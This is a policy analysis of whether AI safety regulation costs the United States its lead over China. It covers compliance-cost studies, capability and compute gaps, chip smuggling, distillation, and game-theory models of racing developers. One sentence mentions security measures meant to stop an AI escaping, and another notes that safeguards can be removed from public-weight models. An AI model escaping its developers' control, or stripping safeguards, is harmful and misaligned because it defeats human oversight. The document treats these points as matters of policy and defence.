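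A rule that holds back development does more damage, because the delay recurs. Suppose a developer needs six months to produce each generation of models, and a rule forbids it to start on the next until officials have spent a month reviewing the last one. Each generation now takes seven months, while a rival that faces no such rule still takes six. The developer would lose a four-month lead after four generations, or 28 months.

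A rule that requires testing before release can slow research as well as delay the release, if the engineers who answer the testers' questions would otherwise be designing the next model. A developer can reduce this delay to research by hiring a separate team, as The Future Society assumed it would, but only if it can find people who understand the model well enough.

### Meta's 590,000 hours

Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on the EU's Digital Markets Act. ITIF equates this to 355 engineers working for a year on "compliance documentation" and describes the engineers as "completing paperwork for a foreign regulator".

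The figure of 590,000 hours comes from a compliance report that Meta (2024) published in March of that year. Over two years, Meta's engineers changed its products. They let people use Facebook and Instagram without combining their data, offered a paid version without advertisements, built a way for other messaging services to connect to WhatsApp and Messenger, and made it easier for users to move their data elsewhere. Very little of this work was paperwork, and none of it involved testing an AI model. Meta equates the hours to "over six decades" of engineering work, which is correct only if an engineer works 24 hours a day.

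Meta also had a reason to count generously, since it was trying to convince the European Commission that it took the law seriously. The cost was still real, and at $250 an hour, the work would have cost about $150 million. That would ruin most start-ups, but it is tiny compared with the $650 billion that Meta and three other American companies planned to spend in 2026. Most of the engineers who rebuild account settings probably don't train frontier models.

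Other large platforms complain of similar burdens. On the day the EU penalised Apple for breaking the same law, the company said it had spent "hundreds of thousands of engineering hours" on it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta assembled a team of more than 1,000 people to work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's companion law on platforms (Meta, 2024). These examples show how much work it takes to redesign services that hundreds of millions of people already use. A law that told frontier developers to redesign their models could require just as much work, but a duty to publish a safety policy requires much less.

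The Digital Markets Act has also delayed AI products in Europe. According to ITIF, Microsoft postponed the European launch of its AI assistant because it was unsure how to comply. Alphabet argued at a workshop in July 2025 that the law delays new technologies and makes Europeans "second-class" digital citizens (Kirkwood, 2025, *Digital Markets Act Workshops*). These delays affect only the European release of products, while development continues in California.

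### PerceptIn and the 17 per cent

Richardson and Tanenblatt write that PerceptIn, a small company that made self-driving vehicles, budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations, faced costs of over $344,000 per project, and has since gone out of business.

Their figures go back to Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. The paper describes three projects, none of them in the United States:

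- In China, no rules yet existed for such vehicles, so the company designed its own tests to persuade officials. A test site cost $300,000 a year.
- A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 days of staff time, or $10,000, and used 400 days, or $200,000, because each answer led to more questions.
- In Japan, the company spent two years and $500,000 on publicity and preparation to win the government's confidence.

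The $10,000 budget is therefore for one European project, while the $344,000 is the company's average across its projects. Comparing the two makes the overrun look far larger than the twentyfold one that Wu and Liu report. The costs also came from putting driverless vehicles on public roads, where officials would scrutinise them whether or not the software counted as AI. In China and Japan, the trouble was partly that no clear procedure existed. Wu and Liu conclude that AI needs a specialised regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, the kind of regulator Sacks warned against.

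Richardson and Tanenblatt also credit "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" with finding that higher compliance costs turn a start-up's 13 per cent profit margin into a 7 per cent loss. The two executives wrote that analysis themselves, and HKS Student Policy Review, a student journal at the school, published a version of it as *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*. The analysis is a spreadsheet exercise about an imaginary company with $2 million in revenue, whose fixed compliance cost rises from $200,000 to $600,000. For an imaginary "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue, the same increase cuts the margin only from 22 to 20 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence of what any law costs.

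The claim that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system also comes from Europe. Richardson and Tanenblatt attribute it to "industry estimates". It matches a figure from a 2020 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies, done before the AI Act was in its final form. A think tank then applied that figure to all AI investment, and Mueller announced the result in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*.

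The researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 per cent applies only to high-risk systems, which they took to be about a tenth of all AI systems, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements already. If high-risk systems cost about as much as others, the average across all AI would be at most 1.7 per cent. CEPS accepted that some small firms would face heavy costs. A company that needs a quality management system and has none would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

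Small firms also lose time. A company can need 6 to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, and Europe's standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, and a company could work on several standards at once, but small companies cannot assign a team to each standard as large ones can.

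California's official estimate for a narrower duty, carrying out risk assessments under its privacy law, is much lower. The state's economists expected each business to spend 120 hours on these in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or under $7,000 in total, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* But the law covers 52,326 businesses, so the combined cost could reach about $354 million, compared with the $25 million that Alexander allows for testing a frontier model. A rule about uses of AI can cost a country more than one about frontier models because so many organisations have to follow it.

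Alexander makes a similar distinction. He worries much less about SB 53 than about Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would require schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Some of these institutions might never adopt AI as a result. Because he expects China to compete mainly on applications, he thinks such laws could harm the American position more than any safety test, and that a lead in compute would not make up for the harm.

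### Apps that nobody launched

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allowed economists to study whether regulation keeps new products from being launched. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

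The apps that left the store had few users, so their loss did little harm. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers can't reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, and higher launch costs therefore deter some that would have succeeded. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

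The study has no good control group because the GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer lives, which left hardly any apps unaffected. Apple's store saw a similar fall in new apps, so a change in Google's own policy is an unlikely explanation, but something else that affected both stores in 2018 could also explain the fall. A survey of 650 German developers supports the conclusion that the GDPR caused it. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

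In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that European start-ups made fewer and smaller deals than start-ups elsewhere after the regulation took effect, especially if they were new or worked with data. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared changes in European and American deals between 2014 and 2019. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent, and the amounts invested fell by 13.2 per cent. EU deals led by European investors fell by 13 per cent, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

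The difference suggests that uncertainty caused much of the harm. Investors in California found it harder than investors in Berlin to judge whether a start-up complied, and Americans increasingly joined deals that Europeans led. Such uncertainty may fade as courts and regulators settle what a law means, but the data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether it did. The estimates are also relative to the United States, so an American boom in those years could account for part of the gap.

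These studies are mainly evidence about how AI laws would affect companies that build applications on AI models, because the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data, even a student with one app. Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### French firms with 49 employees

Exempting small firms from a regulation gives firms near the size limit a reason not to grow. In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, and unusually many French companies stay just below that size. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting.

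Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Since these firms might differ from others in other ways, they also looked at what happened when demand rose in a firm's export markets. Other firms responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. A firm that expects a new product to push it over the threshold has less reason to invent one. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

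The rules reduced only incremental innovation. Firms just below the threshold were no less likely to produce radical patents, perhaps because only a breakthrough is worth the extra burden. Frontier models are more like breakthroughs than small improvements. A developer with $490 million in revenue would be very unlikely to turn customers away to avoid the duties that SB 53 imposes at $500 million.

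### Rules that spur innovation

Other research finds that rules can increase innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation where laws made workers harder to dismiss. They attribute this to employees putting more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to sack them and keep the gains. The evidence is mixed, because another team that studied the same changes in American state law found that productivity and employment fell.

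In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues more broadly that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". This overstates the standards' role, since subsidies also helped both companies. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, whose 2017 review Abiri cites, concluded more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets also conflicts with what happened to American investment in Europe after the GDPR.

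Environmental rules mostly encouraged the kind of innovation they required, such as cleaner engines. By analogy, AI safety rules should encourage better monitoring, testing and security more than better models in general. Some of those improvements would still help the United States compete with China. Alexander argues that security measures meant to stop an AI from escaping also keep foreign spies out, and that chip tracking introduced for safety reasons would make smuggling harder. He therefore thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules slow the United States down relative to China or speed it up.

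### Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the argument, often made by opponents of regulation, that strict rules explain Europe's shortage of frontier developers. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind but attributes the gap to more basic features of the American system that the EU has failed to copy. These include deep capital markets and a single large home market, whereas a European start-up has to deal with many languages and national laws.

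Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips would struggle to raise the money in Europe, whatever the regulations.

Timing also counts against the simplest version of the argument that regulation caused Europe to fall behind. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR took effect, and the AI Act's duties for model developers began only in August 2025, when Europe was already far behind. Companies may have held back in anticipation of the Act, but they are unlikely to have done so before the Commission proposed it in 2021.

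The effects of rules and capital are hard to separate, however. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed both in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The GDPR studies suggest how they combine. Europe has few large funds of its own, so its start-ups depend on American investors, who withdrew most clearly when the law took effect. The same law would probably have done less harm in a country with plenty of local capital. Fragmentation is also partly a regulatory problem. Much of it consists of 27 sets of national rules, so a single European law can reduce it.

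Bradford's argument is therefore stronger as a reply to people who blame regulation for most of the gap than as evidence that regulation costs nothing. It also suggests that the United States, which has far more capital and a larger common market, could bear rules that would badly hurt a European start-up.

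## How large the American lead is and what it depends on

How much these drawbacks matter depends on the size of the American lead. Most estimates put American models four to eight months ahead of Chinese models in capability. The United States has between three and ten times as much compute as China, and its advantage in newly added chips is even larger. But Chinese models are already used more than American ones on at least one popular service.

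### Capability

To express the lead in months, evaluators give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then look up when an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

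CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was close to that average. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months that summer. After Kimi K3 came out, the Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* suggested that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

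Estimates of the lead differ partly because evaluators calculate it in different ways. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models released in January and May score 100 and 110, and a Chinese model released in July scores 108. The Chinese model is six months behind if the evaluator counts from the January model, the last one it beats, and two months behind if the evaluator counts from the May model. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives a gap of about three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines of this kind.

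The choice of tests matters more. On a set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. Models look alike on old public tests because the best models get nearly everything right and developers may have trained them on the questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

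Gaps given as percentages can be misleading, because a gap of 3 per cent is compatible with a lead of six months if the test is easy enough. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October.

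The lead is shorter in some skills than in others. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example was a Z.ai model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly under six months, but the Z.ai model's weights are public, so anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing time can remove its safeguards.

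*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models, although it had beaten some of them at ordinary coding. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. UK AISI found that this model, from October, performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June.

Most of these comparisons use released models, so they understate the American lead when an American company keeps its best model for internal use for several months, and overstate it when a Chinese company does the same.

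### Compute

The American lead is smallest when measured by number of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or about three times as many. The lead in computing power is larger because the American chips are better. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China's stock had the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at the equivalent of more than 15 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the chips Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so those five companies alone had roughly five times as much computing power as China. Scott Alexander's estimate, which the cost calculations above use, was tenfold.

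The American advantage is larger in new chips than in existing compute, so the gap in total compute should grow. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much compute each country would add in 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's B300 chip. American firms would produce 6.89 million units, three-quarters of which would stay in the United States, and Chinese firms would produce 167,000. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China.

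If smugglers took 4 per cent of American production, China would gain about 276,000 units, more than its own factories would make, and the American advantage would fall to about 11-fold. The think tank also considered open sales of the B30A, a chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price, and, in a later report, the older H200.

| What reaches China in 2026 | American compute added, relative to China's |
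|---|---|
| No American chips | 31-fold |
| 4 per cent of American chips, through smuggling | 11- to 12-fold |
| B30A chips, at Nvidia's former share of sales to China | 4-fold or less |
| B30A and similar chips from all American makers | China slightly ahead |
| H200 chips, without limits | 1.2- to 6.7-fold |

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, summarised the American lead as about tenfold with smuggling and twofold with open sales. The H200 range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much China would buy, or how often American developers will use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newer chips support. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 21- to 49-fold without exports or smuggling, due entirely to the uncertainty about arithmetic.

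Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, had an output of 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025, according to estimates collected by the Institute for Progress. The think tank did not expect that share to grow in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a comparison with Nvidia alone, which puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to Feith's figures, Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

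The United States leads by only a few months despite having much more compute. National totals exaggerate the compute advantage because several American developers share the chips and use many of them to serve customers. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one developer to compete. Chinese companies also have access to compute that these totals leave out, and they learn from American models.

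### Use

By Graylin and Rosenwasser's count, Chinese open-weight models had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on the routing service OpenRouter in 2026.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that most are developers who can easily switch models, so price matters a great deal to them. The figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under contract. The figures also measure usage, not spending. If the Chinese models cost a fifth as much as the others, 61 per cent of usage would bring in only about 24 per cent of the revenue.

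But OpenRouter's data also omit Chinese models that companies run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that such use is already widespread in the American economy and hard to track, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. The committees investigating this use obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of Chinese models' share of the whole market.

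Chinese models are popular but have not made their developers rich. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, though it had doubled every year since 2022. According to the House report, leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, supported by state investors and subsidised compute, and some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. If prices rise, some customers who came for cheap models will probably leave.

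### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the middle estimate, 660,000, at about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade records suggest that some of the chips pass through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

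Enforcing chip export controls costs little compared with what is at stake. Alexander puts the relevant budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, at about $50 million a year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their chips remain in authorised places.

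A Chinese company can also use American chips without bringing them into China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal because the controls covered selling chips but not renting time on them in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves such rented compute out of its totals for China, so those totals overstate the Chinese disadvantage.

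On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule began to require licences for giving Chinese companies large amounts of overseas compute. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It has long released a major model about every six months, but unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027.

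Slower releases would lengthen the average American lead even if each new Kimi model came as close to the frontier as the last. A company's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is three months longer than on release day if it releases every six months, and six months longer if it releases every 12. By lengthening Moonshot's release cycle from six months to 12, the rule could add about three months to the American lead over the company, far more than Alexander estimates safety laws would shorten it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

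These are early reports about a rule that was a week old. Moonshot may keep some of its overseas compute under licence or find more in China, and Chinese companies have got round earlier controls.

### The H200 and the dispute over chip controls

In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its controls by setting out terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, while Congress was looking at ways to restrict remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology said in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that these moves sent mixed signals about American goals. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. Khan and colleagues calculated that Chinese developers could use the H200 to build training clusters as capable as the best American ones for about 50 per cent more.

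The new policy limits how many H200s China can buy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimated the limit at 900,000 chips, or about two years of Chinese production, and expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first. If China bought all 900,000 in one year and smuggled nothing, the American advantage in new compute would fall from 31-fold to about 13-fold.

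Beijing, however, discouraged its companies from buying the H200, and by April 2026 China had received none. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip in 2025. The Institute for Progress suggested that Beijing may have wanted to guarantee Huawei customers, or may have been refusing weaker chips in the hope of being offered better ones. The think tank expected any such ban to be short, because Chinese factories could not meet the demand. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it will give up more compute for self-reliance than the think tank expected.

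The dispute over chip controls centres on that willingness. Critics say the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after Nvidia's official exports stopped. Chatham House argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only one reason.

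Supporters of the chip export controls reply that Huawei's sales are limited by a shortage of machines and components rather than by demand. By the Institute for Progress' figures, 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI chips come out of the factory working, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's newest ones. China was also expected to make enough advanced memory in 2026 for only about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without taking business from Huawei. This argument depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment staying in place.

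Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, it claimed that a new design let a model with 750 billion parameters perform like one three or four times the size. But American engineers want efficient models too, and Alexander argues that Chinese models have been no more efficient than American ones once all the chips are counted.

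The evidence that the controls are slowing China down now is fairly strong. Chinese executives complain about the chip shortage, and Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". The long-run effect is much less certain. Alexander reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. If the controls bring that date forward by two years, the United States will have traded a larger lead in the 2020s for a smaller one in the 2030s. That trade would make sense only to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI to come soon.

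### Distillation, theft and money

Distillation lets Chinese developers get more from the compute they have. American companies have become better at detecting it, and this seems to have slowed at least one Chinese developer. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the safeguards did contribute to the delay, Z.ai depends on American models' answers.

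Kimi K3's weak hacking results may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects them with the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss, and American models often refuse to help with hacking. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, so the pattern does not hold for every Chinese developer.

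Theft of the weights would be much worse, since it could erase an eight-month lead, at least until the next model. Chip controls would still limit the damage, because a country with a fifth or a tenth of the compute could run far fewer copies of the stolen model.

Money also supports the American lead. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global. Talent is more evenly spread, and even Anthropic describes Chinese researchers as world-class. The United States is therefore less likely to stay ahead through better ideas alone, since good researchers can soon reproduce an idea once they know it works.

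### Why security may widen the lead more than speed

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped advancing. Given an American lead of four to eight months, this implies that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its current speed without new American models and methods to copy. This is a guess, but Z.ai's delay is consistent with it.

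Suppose a Chinese company takes six months to reproduce whatever an American company releases. If the American company doubles its speed, the Chinese company is still six months behind. The gap in capability grows, because the American company makes more progress in those six months, but the lead in time stays the same. Suppose instead that better security stops the copying, and that the Chinese company on its own advances only half as fast as the American one. The lead then grows by half a month every month, from six months to twelve in a year.

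Security also affects how much the United States could safely slow down. Once the copying has stopped, the American company could halve its speed and keep the same lead. If the copying continues, the same slowdown would let the Chinese company gradually catch up, because its own work would match the American speed and copying would add to its progress. An American slowdown slows China most when China depends heavily on copying, but the American lead is also least secure then.

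A company that sells access to its models can't completely prevent others from copying them, because customers need useful answers and a distiller can pose as a customer. Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers and change jobs. But imperfect safeguards can still gain a few months, which is most of the present lead. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in chip controls and curbing distillation could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, though it would benefit from both measures, and its estimate assumes that Chinese companies find no new way around them. Even half of that gain would be worth more than the 30 days that Trump's order asks developers to give government testers.

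## How rivals respond to one side's restraint: models and experiments

No government has yet slowed its frontier developers enough to show how a rival country would react. Researchers have studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and with experiments in which people or language models play a simplified race. Many of the game-theory models are about companies rather than countries, and all of them use assumed numbers. They are more useful for identifying what a rival's response depends on than for predicting that response.

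### Safety against speed

Much of this work starts from the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

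Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s, which is the probability that the winner avoids a disaster. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety cuts in deciding the winner. Winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also increases the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams take full precautions if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

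If μ is 2, two fully hostile teams take full precautions. Three such teams cut their precautions to two-thirds of the full level, which creates a 33 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 60 per cent, but halving their hostility lowers it to 20 per cent.

Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the chance is 42 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. One exception Armstrong and colleagues found is that adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, since the winner will probably be a strong team that had no need to take chances.

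On this reasoning, headlines about how far China had closed the gap could make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Information has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two companies that keep adjusting their speed while safety methods improve at a fixed rate. If the companies can hide their internal capabilities for a while, they find it harder to keep to a slow pace, probably because a company that sees a rival's sprint early can respond, leaving the rival less to gain. Telling rivals who is ahead may therefore do harm unless each can also see and respond to what the other is doing now.

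*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that the outcome also depends on the risk of disaster. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, the companies may settle into either, depending on what each expects of the other. Whether they stop also depends on trust. If each company can see at once when the other stops, and each is nearly sure that the other is rational, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

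### When a racing company would slow down

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to quantify the pressure to race. The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, covers the period between AI that can do a company's machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the remainder serves customers. A company that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but its work adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's business.

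A racing company accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols have these meanings:

- V, the value of a month, is how much danger the industry removes if every company takes one more month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).
- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for arriving a month later.
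- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. Each month ahead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by e^κ.
- π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain.

The condition compares what a company gains and loses by waiting a month alone. The company slows one of N programmes, so it removes only V/N of the danger. It loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

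Gan assumes three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5. Under these assumptions, a company that waits a month loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff through discounting and 2.5 per cent through worse odds, a total of 2.75 per cent. It gains only a third of V, so waiting is worthwhile only if V is at least three times that loss, or about 8.3 per cent.

Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so their odds of winning don't change, and each gets the full benefit of everyone's delay. The condition becomes V ≥ r, and a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 per cent, a threshold 33 times lower than when the companies race. When the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a racing company turns down a month's delay unless the same delay by all three would cut that risk by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, it would accept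 a month that cut the risk by less than a tenth of a point.

### Eighteen months against 69

Gan then calculates how fast companies would go in different circumstances.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing companies | 95 per cent | 14.6 months | 81 per cent |
| Three racing companies | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
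| Two racing companies | 11 per cent | 27.7 months | 53 per cent |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 per cent | 30 months | 47 per cent |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

A company that uses only 0.06 per cent of its compute for research has almost stopped, but it still finishes within six years because Gan assumes that its compute doubles every six months. After 69 months the company would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so even 0.06 per cent of it would be more than the company's entire starting compute. But investors might not keep paying for so many chips if the models hardly improved. The companies' payoffs also leave out what customers pay them along the way.

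The other inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to make the formula produce that result. The 8.3 per cent is therefore the amount of competitive pressure that would explain a race as fast as the one Gan assumed, rather than a measurement of actual pressure.

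The results change a good deal if the risk is smaller. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, racing companies stop slowing down once a month is worth 1.7 per cent, and a common rule cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and each company's disregard for the danger to others would already make it spend more than half its compute on research.

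Delay helps in this model only because Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model by nearly two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only add months spent with dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Amodei and Lifland disagree about much the same thing when they argue over what another year of alignment research would achieve.

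### One company's restraint and the Accord

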